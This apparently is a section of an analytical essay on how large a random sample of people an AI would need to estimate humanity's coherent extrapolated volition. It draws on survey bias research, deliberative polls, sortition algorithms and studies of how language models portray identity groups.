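Such close results are a real possibility. Bhattacharyya and Dey cite Xia's result that if voters choose independently with the same probabilities, the margin under most common voting rules is very likely to be proportional either to the number of voters or to its square root. The square root of 8.2 billion is about 91,000. With a margin of 91,000 votes, 1/ε² is about 8.2 billion, so sampling would save almost nothing.

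The voting rule also affects the sample size. If each person names one favourite, the required sample doesn't grow with the number of options. For the single transferable vote, which eliminates options one at a time, the smallest sample that Bhattacharyya and Dey proved sufficient grows roughly with the cube of that number. The formulas in *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) guarantee 99% confidence at a 1% margin with about 240,000 people for a vote on favourites, and 1.6 million if the top two options go to a runoff.

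CEV avoids some of these problems because the AI leaves a matter alone if humanity is evenly divided. The difficult cases are those where agreement is close to whatever level the AI requires before it acts. If the AI holds back whenever the sample leaves it unclear whether agreement reaches that level, the usual downside is delay. The AI might also have to choose between two acceptable plans, one preferred by 50.01% of people and the other by 49.99%. Picking the wrong one would disappoint 1.6 million more people than necessary, a small error among 8.2 billion.

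### Strong wishes and shared histories

Coherence also depends on how strongly people feel. This is much harder to estimate from a sample than yes-or-no answers are, because the standard deviation of strengths has no upper limit, while that of yes-or-no answers can't exceed 0.5.

Suppose one person in 10,000 opposes a project 20,000 times as strongly as everyone else supports it. In total, opposition outweighs support by two to one. A random sample of 2,650 people has a 77% chance of including no opponent, in which case it shows mild, unanimous support. If it includes one, opposition appears to outweigh support by more than seven to one. The AI would need to sample about 200,000 people to identify even which side is stronger overall with 99% confidence.

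Capping the strength of each wish would solve this. Under quadratic voting, for example, someone with 100 credits can cast at most ten votes on one issue. But the cap also determines how much an intense wish can count, so the builders would need a better reason for it than making the sample smaller.

The formulas also assume the result is an average of separate answers. If people grow up together, as Yudkowsky wants, some results will depend on how they influence one another. For example, people might adopt a new custom only once a quarter of their acquaintances have. A panel of 1,000 then produces one history, in which the custom either spreads or dies out. If it spreads in seven panels out of ten, the AI has only ten observations, even though it has extrapolated 10,000 people. The 95% confidence interval for the share of panels in which the custom would spread runs from 35% to 93%.

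Even weak influence among panel members makes their answers less informative. If the answers of any two members of a panel have a correlation of r, the error variance for a panel of m people is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if they answered independently. With r = 0.05 and panels of 1,000, the factor is about 51, so 10,000 people give only about as much precision as 200 independent people. Dividing the same people into 200 panels of 50 raises that to about 2,900, if the correlation stays the same.

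Extrapolating everyone together would not remove this uncertainty, because each run would produce only one of humanity's possible histories. Many small panels can show much more of the range of possible histories, but a custom may spread differently among 50 people than among billions, just as 300 simulated New Yorkers could not reproduce a city's epidemic. The AI could run panels of 50, 500 and 5,000 people and compare the outcomes. If the outcome keeps changing with panel size, adding more small panels won't correct for their size.

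### If extra people add little

The commenter had objected that the error might shrink more slowly than Manfred's square-root rule predicts, or not at all. The commenter then reconsidered and concluded that Manfred had been too pessimistic about small samples, since little is lost by leaving out people who would add little.

The table tests this by supposing that one person's evidence leaves an error of 100%, and that the error then shrinks at different rates.

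| Error shrinks with | Error left with 1,000 people | Error left with 8.2 billion | People needed to reach 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| the square root of n | 3.2% | 0.001% | 2,500 |
| the fourth root of n | 18% | 0.3% | 6.25 million |
| the tenth root of n | 50% | 10% | 10¹⁷ |
| nothing (it stays the same) | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

The commenter's conclusion follows fully only in the last row. With the fourth root, each extra person removes a smaller fraction of the remaining error than with the square root. But far more error remains, so extending the sample from 1,000 people to everyone removes nearly 18 percentage points of error instead of about three. Slow convergence would be a good reason to stop at 1,000 people if the AI already knew that their answer was accurate, but it is also a reason to doubt that the answer is accurate. In the last row, neither the first thousand people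 nor any extra people help, so the AI needs a different method.

The table is also based on treating living people as evidence about an abstract procedure beyond them. If the target is what those people would want, extrapolating all of them leaves no sampling error, however complicated their wishes are. This target is closer to Yudkowsky's definition, and it makes the loss from a small sample larger than the commenter supposed.

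Hoeffding's bound gives a rough idea of how the number of people needed grows with the complexity of the procedures considered. A computer can write 2ᵇ procedures in b bits. To measure how well all of them suit humanity, within two points and with 99% confidence, about 870,000 people are enough if b is 1,000, and about 870 million if b is a million. These are cautious guarantees, and the AI might succeed with far fewer people.

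Checking one finished procedure is much easier. The AI can search for a procedure using a small sample, then measure support for it in a fresh random sample of a few thousand people. The size of this second sample doesn't depend on the procedure's complexity. If 90% of the first sample would endorse the result but only 60% of the second would, the AI has fitted the procedure to the people it examined and needs to search with a larger sample. Each time it revises the procedure, it needs to check the new version on a new sample, or it will gradually fit the second sample too.

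### Errors that stay the same size

These numbers hold only if extrapolation is right on average. If the method instead overstates support by three points for every kind of person, the typical total error is √(3² + s²) points, where s is the standard error in points. For a question that divides humanity evenly, this gives the following results.

| People extrapolated | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
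|---|---|---|
| 280 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 2,650 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 24,000 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 8.2 billion | 0 | 3.0 |

Beyond about 280 people, chance is already the smaller problem. Going from 1,000 people to everyone removes only 0.4 points of error.

With the same three-point bias and true support of 80%, the 99% interval from a sample of 2,650 people will contain the true value only about 10% of the time. The interval from 24,000 people is narrower and will almost never contain it.

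If the builders could show that bias was at most one point, that would leave one point of Yudkowsky's margin for chance, and they would need about 10,600 people. If bias might reach two points, no sample would be large enough, even one that included all of humanity.

### Who gets into the data

Bias can also come from which people the AI extrapolates. Meng showed that the error of any sample average, random or not, is exactly

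sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

The first term, ρ, is the data defect correlation, which measures how strongly people's answers correlate with whether they are in the sample. The middle term falls to zero as the sample approaches the whole population, and σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population. The identity assumes only that the recorded answers are correct, so it doesn't cover mistakes in the extrapolation.

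Random sampling keeps ρ, the correlation between whether people answer and what they answer, at around 1/√N, or 0.00001 for humanity, but it can be much larger when people choose whether to take part. Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 American election that ρ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. If voters are evenly divided, a correlation of this size requires only that 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer and 1.05% of everyone else does.

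The figure of 400 comes from the formula n/((N − n)ρ²). Kish's effective sample size accounts for uneven weights but, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains, leaves out any selection bias that remains after weighting. Meng's version includes that bias.

An AI might extrapolate the people who have left the most detailed records. Suppose it covered half of humanity, 4.1 billion people, and having good records had a correlation of 0.05 with the answer. The result would be no more accurate than extrapolating 400 people chosen at random. At 99% coverage, it would be about as accurate as a random sample of 40,000, but would take about three million times as much computation as extrapolating 2,650 people chosen at random.

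Vaccination surveys provide a real test because official records show roughly what the results should have been. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
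| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 a round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

In April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. It drew on active Facebook users and didn't weight its answers by education or race. The Census survey weighted by both and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. It could invite only the roughly 81% of households for which it had a mobile number or email address, and it didn't correct for political party or rural residence.

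Axios-Ipsos recruited by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people without them. When one of its surveys was weighted only by age and sex, much as the Facebook survey was, the error grew by just one percentage point, so careful recruitment explains more of Axios-Ipsos's accuracy than weighting does. Being small did not itself make a survey more accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with known vaccination rates and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points.

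Even matching a sample to the population on known traits may not be enough. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 American election, matched to the adult population on traits such as sex and race. For predicting Trump's share of the vote, the 4,222 respondents in Texas gave as much information as 19 randomly chosen people, and the 88 in Wyoming as much as 17. Using the average data defect correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 estimates cut the typical error from 13 points to 5. This worked because the same candidate had stood before and the earlier result was known. CEV has no such earlier result, and Meng notes that a sample contains no direct information about its own data defect correlation, since everyone in it took part.

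### People who refuse or cannot be reached

If the AI draws people at random and some then refuse, the resulting error is easier to limit. The error in the sample average is the share of people who refused multiplied by the difference between the average for those who took part and the average for those who didn't.

Suppose the AI invites 3,300 random people and 20% refuse. After reflection, 82% of the participants would support a proposal, compared with 72% of those who refused. True support is 80%, so the sample overstates it by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which is as large as Yudkowsky's whole margin. Inviting ten times as many people would leave this error unchanged, but persuading three quarters of the refusers to take part would cut it to about half a point.

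People the project cannot invite have the same effect. If a government with 1.4 billion citizens barred the project, 17% of humanity would be missing, and a 20-point difference between its citizens and everyone else would cause an error of 3.4 points. Leaving out a few remote communities totaling a million people could change a worldwide figure by at most 0.01 points, though the omission might matter greatly to those communities.

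The AI wouldn't know how large the difference was. In the example with 20% refusals, support across everyone invited could be anywhere from 66%, if all the refusers were opposed, to 86%, if they were all in favour. Chooi cites a similar calculation by Dominitz and Manski, who found that a poll with a reported error of about 3% had a possible error of about 49% once they allowed for nonrespondents holding any opinion.

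To narrow that range, the builders could select a random tenth of the refusers and put much more effort into answering their objections. If most of this group then agreed to take part, the AI could use their answers to estimate what the other refusers would want. Some uncertainty would remain because of the few who still refused, but the range would be smaller.

### What would settle it

The AI can test for chance error by comparing independent random samples. It can also check whether the difference between them halves each time it quadruples their size, which would show whether Manfred's square-root rule holds for the question being asked.

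Agreement between samples can't reveal a bias they share. The Facebook survey persistently overestimated vaccination, so another week of answers would mostly have repeated the error. Finding such a bias requires questions with known answers, such as how people voted, how many were vaccinated, or how they changed their minds after learning something. If the AI gives 99% intervals for 1,000 such questions, about ten should miss the true answer. If 100 miss, its confidence in its other answers is also far too high.

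Passing these checks would still leave some doubt, because, as Bradley and colleagues warn, a survey may be accurate on one question and biased on another. The questions CEV is meant to answer have no known answers, so the best remaining test is to compare the results of separately developed methods. If the methods still differ by three points as the sample grows, at least one of them is biased.

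## Whether reflection makes people more alike

All these sample sizes depend on how much people would still disagree after reflection, which nobody knows. If reflection brought everyone to the same answer, the AI could learn what humanity wants by extrapolating a handful of people. If people stayed as divided as they are now, it would need thousands. If the outcome depended on chance, such as who spoke first in an early discussion, even a large panel might reach only one of many conclusions humanity could have reached.

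Partial agreement doesn't reduce the required sample very much. If reflection turned an even split into 90% against 10%, a margin of error of two percentage points would still take about 1,500 people, instead of 4,150. A handful of people is enough only if agreement is nearly complete, and a sample that small can't establish this. If five random people all give the same answer, as much as 45% of humanity could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Ruling out more than 1% dissent at the same confidence takes about 300 unanimous people, so even a builder who expects convergence has reason to start with a few hundred.

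### Same values, or a bargain

The usual argument for convergence is that human minds are very similar compared with all possible minds, and that many disputes are about facts. If half of humanity opposes a project, and four in five of the opponents do so only because of a false belief, correcting that belief raises support from 50% to 90%. But better information can also divide people who agreed by mistake, as it did with Ana and Ben.

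People could also agree on a plan without having the same values. In the comments on the LessWrong post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, one person expects extrapolated people to compromise on joint aims instead of trying to conquer those they disagree with, citing a historical trend towards cooperation. Another replies that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends.

If people agree because they share the same underlying values, almost any small sample will do. But the outcome of a bargain depends on who takes part and how many people each side represents, so the AI would still need a sample with the right proportions.

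### Everyday manners and ideal worlds

The post itself argues that "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes." A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian may be equally polite neighbours, because ideology has little influence on everyday behaviour. It has more influence on how they vote and which charities they support. Ideology would matter most if each had complete power to redesign the universe, and one person's paradise would then be hell for the others. CEV is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wish to be, so it brings in these ideals.

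It suggests reversing the order by first finding what humanity agrees on and then extrapolating that shared volition. This would take very little computation, since the AI would only have to survey present opinions and run one extrapolation. But it would repeat the error of extrapolating an average person, whose later views may match nobody's. It would also leave out anything people would agree on only after learning more.

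One commenter thinks a good extrapolation would mostly avoid the problem. The AI would model what the fundamentalist would choose if he expected the same consequences from his actions as the AI does, in concrete situations that he would have to live in. It wouldn't model his angry reaction to being told that God doesn't exist. The commenter is unsure how to balance people's stated ideals against their urges. That balance could decide the question because, according to the post, people disagree mostly in their ideals.

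Another commenter mocks the hope that opponents would change their minds once they had overcome their bad childhoods and faulty reasoning. People on any side of a disagreement can believe this about the others. A method that treated all lasting disagreement as a fault to correct would always make people converge, whatever they were like. The builders could test for this by checking whether the method still lets people differ where nobody is mistaken, for example in their taste in music.

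### A weekend in Dallas

Deliberative polls provide the closest human evidence. One such poll, America in One Room, brought 526 registered American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after discussing them in random groups of about 13. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared the participants with a control group of 844 people.

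The researchers counted 26 proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats chose one end of the scale, at least 15% of Republicans chose the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. The change was significant compared with the control group on 20, counting one proposal where the parties ended up on the same side. Across all 26, the average gap fell from 3.9 points to 3.0, so just over three quarters of it remained.

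| Proposal | Gap before | Gap after | How opinions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.8 | 2.3 | Both parties against, Republicans more |
| Savings bond for every newborn | 4.1 | 2.2 | Both parties against, Democrats more |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 2.9 | 2.4 | Both parties in favour, Republicans more |
| Green New Deal | 4.6 | 5.0 | Both parties slightly against |

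In all four cases, the parties moved in the same direction, usually by different amounts, rather than meeting in the middle. This somewhat supports the idea that people with opposing politics respond to many of the same arguments.

People who started at 0 or 10 could only move inwards, so some of their change would have happened anyway. But on all 26 proposals, they moved closer together by significantly more than similar people in the control group did.

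The other 21 proposals were less polarised, and the parties moved significantly closer on only five of them. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, offer a theoretical reason to expect this difference. They define "full-consideration" attitudes as the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is close to extrapolated volition. Good discussion brings people closer when one-sided news and like-minded friends have pushed them further apart than these attitudes would. It spreads them out when ignorance and lack of interest have kept them near the middle. Reflection could therefore reduce disagreement on familiar party quarrels and increase it on questions few people have considered, which probably include most questions about the distant future.

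Even the narrowing on the polarised proposals would only slightly reduce the sample needed. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the parties are equally large, and the spread within each party stays the same. Cutting the gap between the parties from 3.9 points to 3.0 then lowers the total variance, and therefore the number of people needed, by 13%.

Most of the change did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined the answers on the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Across all the proposals, the remaining change seemed to disappear when participants were compared with the control group, although the two groups voted differently a year later.

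The researchers argue that fading doesn't undermine the poll's purpose, which is to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. An AI could keep the arguments fresh for extrapolated people, which would prevent them from reverting if the participants reverted because they forgot. But if the participants reverted because they went home to their usual friends and news, extrapolated people would revert too wherever the AI modelled realistic companions.

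### Clearer disagreement

Discussion can also make disagreement easier to resolve without reducing it. Suppose a third of a population ranks coal above gas and gas above wind, another third ranks gas above wind and wind above coal, and the rest rank wind above coal and coal above gas. Majorities then prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal, so each option loses to another.

This can't happen if everyone judges the options along the same line, for example from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point on that line. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The favourite of the person in the middle then beats every other option in a majority vote.

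*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) examined rankings on 13 issues from nine deliberative polls to find, for each issue, the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted one common line. On average, this share rose by 10 percentage points after deliberation. It rose by 13 points on the ten less familiar issues but did not rise on the three that the public had already discussed heavily, such as the future of the British monarchy. The share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end, compared with 5 among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed.

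Agreement on the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. It tended to fall on the issues where preferences became more orderly. The leading option in majority comparisons changed on eight issues, so a survey taken before the discussion would often have produced a different winner.

If fifty years of reflection had the same effect, the AI would still need a large sample, but it would be more likely to find a stable compromise. The middle person in a random sample of 1,000 falls between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of humanity 95% of the time. A compromise that wins a majority might still fail the test for coherence, because people at either end of the line could strongly oppose it.

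In six of the nine polls, all run for Texas electricity companies, separate regional samples answered similar questions. Preferences about energy policy clearly became more orderly in five of the six. This makes the general pattern more believable, but it is weak evidence about the effect of chance events in discussion, because the regions may also have differed from the start.

### The company people keep

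*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a Colorado experiment with nearly the opposite result to the one in Dallas. Sixty-three citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, in separate groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opposite shifts like these partly cancel in an overall average, so an AI that tracked only the average could miss a growing division.

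Fishkin and colleagues describe two reasons why groups go to extremes, both from Sunstein's *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000). Members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their views to fit in with the others.

A deliberative poll limits both effects by giving participants balanced briefings and collecting their answers privately. In Dallas, the moderators also raised arguments that a group had missed. Fishkin and colleagues think people reason more carefully when they expect to have to explain their views.

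Group composition alone could explain much of the difference. In a city where 90% of people share a view, a random group of six has a 53% chance of containing nobody who disagrees. If opinion is evenly split, a random group of 13 will all be on the same side about once in 4,000 draws. But Dallas and Colorado differed in both composition and format, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed.

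Builders of CEV would face the same choice. If the AI models each sampled person with her own friends and colleagues, many people will spend fifty years in groups like those in Boulder or Colorado Springs. If it puts strangers from all over the world into moderated groups, their views may well move closer together. Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up "farther together" suggests mixed groups, but someone still has to decide how mixed, and that decision could affect how much people agree more than the sample size does.

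### Agreement with a machine's help

An AI that mediates between people can produce agreement without changing what anyone wants. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues had small groups in Britain write their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 consensus statements, a second model predicted how much each member would agree with each one, and the system chose the statement with the highest predicted approval. People preferred its statements to the best human-written opinion more than 65% of the time.

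In one example, two people thought speed limits were mostly fine and a third wanted lower ones. The statement was that the limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement and more education about the effects of driving fast. All three might accept those measures, but the third person did not get the lower limits they wanted.

Bakker and colleagues also secretly left some members' opinions out when generating statements, and those members were more likely to disagree with the result. If an AI looked for a compromise among a sample of people, those outside the sample could also be more likely to disagree, unless someone in it held views like theirs.

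Results from 2026 don't suggest that discussion, with or without AI, simply makes people's views more alike. In the DeliberationBench experiment, talking with language models left people's views further apart. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. This can rearrange opinions in ways that standard measures of polarisation may miss.

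### From a weekend to fifty years

If each of the five topics in Dallas had one group discussion and one expert session, participants spent 15 hours on 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes on each. The result is equally consistent with two very different outcomes of further discussion. If every further weekend removed the same share of the remaining gap, less than 1% would be left after 18 weekends. If the first weekend corrected misunderstandings and left only real differences in values, the remaining three quarters of the gap might never close. Moral philosophers still disagree after decades of argument, but they are not a random sample, and none of them has had the knowledge or self-control that CEV assumes.

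A longer experiment could separate some of these possibilities. Researchers could randomly divide 2,400 people into 200 groups of 12, half of them mixed and half like-minded, and give every group the same questions. Of each kind, 50 groups would have balanced briefings and neutral moderators, and 50 would talk freely. The groups would meet every month for several years. Their members would answer the questions in private, and so would a control group that never met. The results would show whether the mix of people or the briefings and moderation matter more, and whether disagreement keeps shrinking or levels off.

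It would also measure the effect of chance. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the discussions add no differences, the averages of mixed groups of 12 should have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points (3/√12). If the standard deviation is 1.5 points instead, differences in how the discussions went have added variation with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and one group's conclusion poorly predicts another's.

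Several years is still a small part of fifty, and real people can live through those years only once. The AI could extrapolate the same person several times, sometimes among people who share her views and other times among people who don't. If her final answer depended on who was around her, her volition on that question would have a wide spread and would count for less under Yudkowsky's rules.

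## What happens to small minorities

A random sample can measure the views of large groups well and still include nobody from a small one. If a group makes up a share p of humanity, each random draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance that a sample of n people includes at least one member is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of including someone from the group, the AI needs about 3/p people.

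| Group's share of humanity | Members | Chance that 1,000 people include one | Sample for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | over 99.99% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | 0.1% | 3 million |

Extrapolating three million people would take about 1/2,700 of the computation needed to extrapolate everyone. At the middle estimate of a brain's computation, it would still take 4.8 × 10³⁰ operations, more than 20 times as many as the training run that Nesov projects for 2031.

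Small groups can add up to a large part of humanity. If everyone belonged to one of 1,000 equal groups, a random sample of 1,000 people would leave out about 368 of the groups. The AI would need to sample about 9,900 people for a 95% chance of including every group.

Methods that make a small sample more precise don't reduce this problem. If the AI had very good predictions for everyone else, 190 full extrapolations could measure worldwide support as precisely as 1,000. But a sample of 190 people has only a 17% chance of including a member of a given one-in-a-thousand group. That chance depends on how many people the AI draws, not on the effective sample size.

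### When nobody objects

In an opinion poll, leaving out one person in a thousand changes the result by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Under CEV, the same omission could reverse a decision, because a few strong objections can outweigh many weak wishes. Yudkowsky thought it should be easier to counter agreement than to create it. Arbital applies this reasoning to animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it without taking control of the AI.

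Arbital models this as a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which each delegate has limited influence but can use much of it on one decision. Suppose every person has 100 points to divide among all the decisions the AI will make. One person in a thousand puts 60 points toward banning a cruel practice, and everyone else puts 0.05 points toward keeping it. For every thousand people, the ban gets 60 points in favor and about 50 against. But 37% of random samples of 1,000 people contain no opponent of the practice. In those samples, the AI would find 50 points for keeping it and none for banning it.

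Small groups have this power only when most people don't care much about the issue. In Arbital's worst case, 90% of humanity would gain so much from hurting artificial people that even a strong minority vote couldn't stop them. Extrapolating every member of the minority instead of a sample wouldn't change that result.

Other people may also object on behalf of a group missing from the sample, as they would for animals. Extrapolated people know far more than living ones, so they might learn about a remote community of 8,200 people and care what happens to it. But they would be acting on their own idea of what the community needs. For example, the community might object to a new medicine for religious reasons that outsiders understand but don't share.

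The AI could also allow for objections it hasn't found. If none of 1,000 random people objects to a plan, as many as 0.3% of humanity, or 25 million people, could still object, at 95% confidence. The AI could therefore add to the sample three imaginary people who each spend all 100 points against the plan. Any plan would then need average support of at least 0.3 points per person. Saving people from starvation would easily pass, while keeping the cruel practice, with 0.05 points per person, would fail. If the sample were 100,000 people and none objected, the required support would fall to 0.003 points. This precaution doesn't help people missing from the sample who need the AI to act, such as those with a rare disease.

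### Reserving places

If the builders know which group a sample might miss, they can sample its members separately. Suppose they reserve 50 of 1,000 places for a group that makes up a thousandth of humanity. Each of the 50 then gets a weight of 0.02 and everyone else in the sample a weight of about 1.05, so the group counts only for its true share. The effective sample size falls from 1,000 to only about 950, and the AI can estimate the group's wishes from 50 people instead of none, one or two.

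Reserving places for one group therefore reduces the effective sample size only slightly, but the reduction grows with the number of groups. With ten groups of this size, half the sample would represent 1% of humanity, and the effective sample size would fall to about 510. Reserving fifty places for each of 1,000 groups would take 50,000 people.

Neyman allocation, the usual statistical rule for dividing a sample among groups, doesn't protect small ones. It makes the overall estimate as precise as possible by giving each group places in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its members' answers. A group that makes up one in 1,000 people gets one place in 1,000 if its answers vary as much as everyone else's, but none if its members all give the same answer, even if that answer is an objection.

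The rule works better if the AI applies it to the strength of people's wishes. If strengths vary 100 times as much within the small group as among other people, the group would get about 91 places in 1,000. The AI would need some idea of these strengths beforehand, perhaps from quick predictions. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) deals with the similar problem of how to divide a fixed budget for human coding among groups of cases. Researchers can also form the groups using a substitute that is easier to obtain than the outcome they want to measure.

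### Quotas in citizens' assemblies

Organisers of citizens' assemblies face a smaller version of the problem. They invite thousands of people at random, but typically only 2% to 5% respond, and graduates are more likely to respond than others. A computer program then picks the panel at random from the volunteers, subject to quotas such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.

Meeting the quotas can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) showed this with data from ten assemblies. In one, organisers needed 110 people from 1,727 volunteers, so the average chance was 6.4%. LEGACY, the program then in wide use, gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less. The paper's program, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. In the same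 assembly, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6%.

LEXIMIN protects individual volunteers more than it protects minorities. The people LEGACY rarely picked were mostly those with many traits that were overrepresented among the volunteers. In the one assembly where the researchers checked combinations of traits, both programs represented those combinations about equally well. Even if every living person had an equal chance of being picked, a one-in-a-million group would be missing from 99.9% of samples of 1,000 people.

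Quotas on single traits can also miss people who combine them. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of young women. A 40-person panel could have 20 women and 20 people under 40, but no women under 40. Setting a quota for each combination soon becomes impossible, because ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of places on a 1,000-person panel.

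*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) places people on a kind of map, with people who have similar traits close together, instead of sorting them into fixed categories. It treats any group as entitled to a share of the panel equal to its share of the population. The method widens circles on the map until each contains enough people to deserve one place, then picks at least one person from every circle. Everyone still has the same overall chance of selection. No group entitled to places could choose its own representatives and make every member more than six times closer to them than to the panel.

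In tests on demographic data, plain random selection often failed badly by this standard when people formed tight clusters and each wanted a few similar members on the panel. It did well when people were more evenly spread out. On a panel of 1,000 for all of humanity, a group needs 8.2 million members to be entitled to one place, so the method's guarantee does not cover smaller groups.

Reserving places for small groups could also tempt people to lie about who they are. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) describes LEXIMIN as highly vulnerable to this, because it raises low chances of selection without regard for high ones. In the earlier example with 50 reserved places, a member of the small group has one chance in 164,000 of selection, and anyone else has one in 8.6 million. Corrective weights remove most of the incentive to lie, since a person who is about 50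 times as likely to get a place counts about one-fiftieth as much. But lying would still improve a person's chance of a voice in the panel's discussions. False claims could also crowd out the real members of a tiny group. If 82,000 people pretended to belong to a community of 8,200, only about one reserved place in 11 would go to a real member.

### Minorities that only reflection would reveal

Nobody can reserve places in the sample for a group that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky expects people to discover that some ordinary practice of today is a terrible crime, as they did with slavery. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If one person in 100,000 would come to see schools this way after fifty years of reflection, and would never accept them, no present survey question identifies those people.

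Reserving places by present traits helps only if those traits are related to the later objection. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2020), in *No Stratification Without Representation*, found that drawing from known groups can make the number of places held by an unknown group vary much less, if the unknown group correlates with the known ones. For example, suppose one person in a thousand would eventually object to something, and all of them live in a region that holds one in 500 of the world's people. If the AI draws two of its 1,000 people from that region, the chance of missing every objector falls from 37% to 25%. If the objectors are spread across the world, it stays at about 37%.

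Some selection methods can make things worse for such groups. LEXIMIN computes a fairly short list of possible panels and picks one of them, so some combinations of people can never occur. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, give every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance. To compare the methods, they removed one category of quotas, such as age, and checked how often the panels still met those quotas. Their method did so more often, mainly because the short lists left a fair fraction of the removed traits with no chance of meeting their quotas. An undiscovered minority also has no quota, so builders who use quotas should leave everything else to chance.

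Predictions that take little compute might let the AI find objectors with a smaller sample. Suppose one person in a million would object, and the AI picks out the 1% of humanity it considers most likely to do so. If that 1% includes 80% of the people who would object, a random sample of 37,500 people from it has a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample from all of humanity would need three million people for the same chance. But if the predictions are no better than guesses, the 1% includes only 1% of the objectors, and sampling from it has no advantage. The AI may also need to find a few objectors by chance before it can learn to recognise others.

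An undiscovered minority may matter less if its members differ from other people because of an argument they accept. In his paper, Yudkowsky considers whether a few rare people might hold the best vision of the future, one that most humans would want once they were wise enough. He replies that extrapolation is supposed to find such a vision. If anyone with enough knowledge would accept the argument against schools, the sampled people will accept it too, as long as the AI presents it to them. But the sampled people can't stand in this way for a minority whose members simply want something different.

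### Answers in a minority's name

Predicting everyone's answer doesn't solve the problem if the model gives every member of a group the most common answer, because the objections of the few who disagree then disappear. Correcting the predictions by fully extrapolating a random sample will bring those objections back only if the sample includes an objector.

Language models have shown this fault. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked four models to answer open questions as members of 16 American identity groups, including Black women, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. They compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 people, who were either real members of each group or outsiders imitating them.

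One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society. The researchers made 24 comparisons of the answers, using four models and six measures of similarity. When the models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to members' own words in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people, so the problem isn't limited to minorities. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to fully see the crowds at the border.

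The researchers suggest that this happens because online text rarely identifies its author's background, and outsiders often write the text that mentions a group by name. Replacing a label such as "Black woman" with a distinctive name often brought the answers closer to those of real members of the group.

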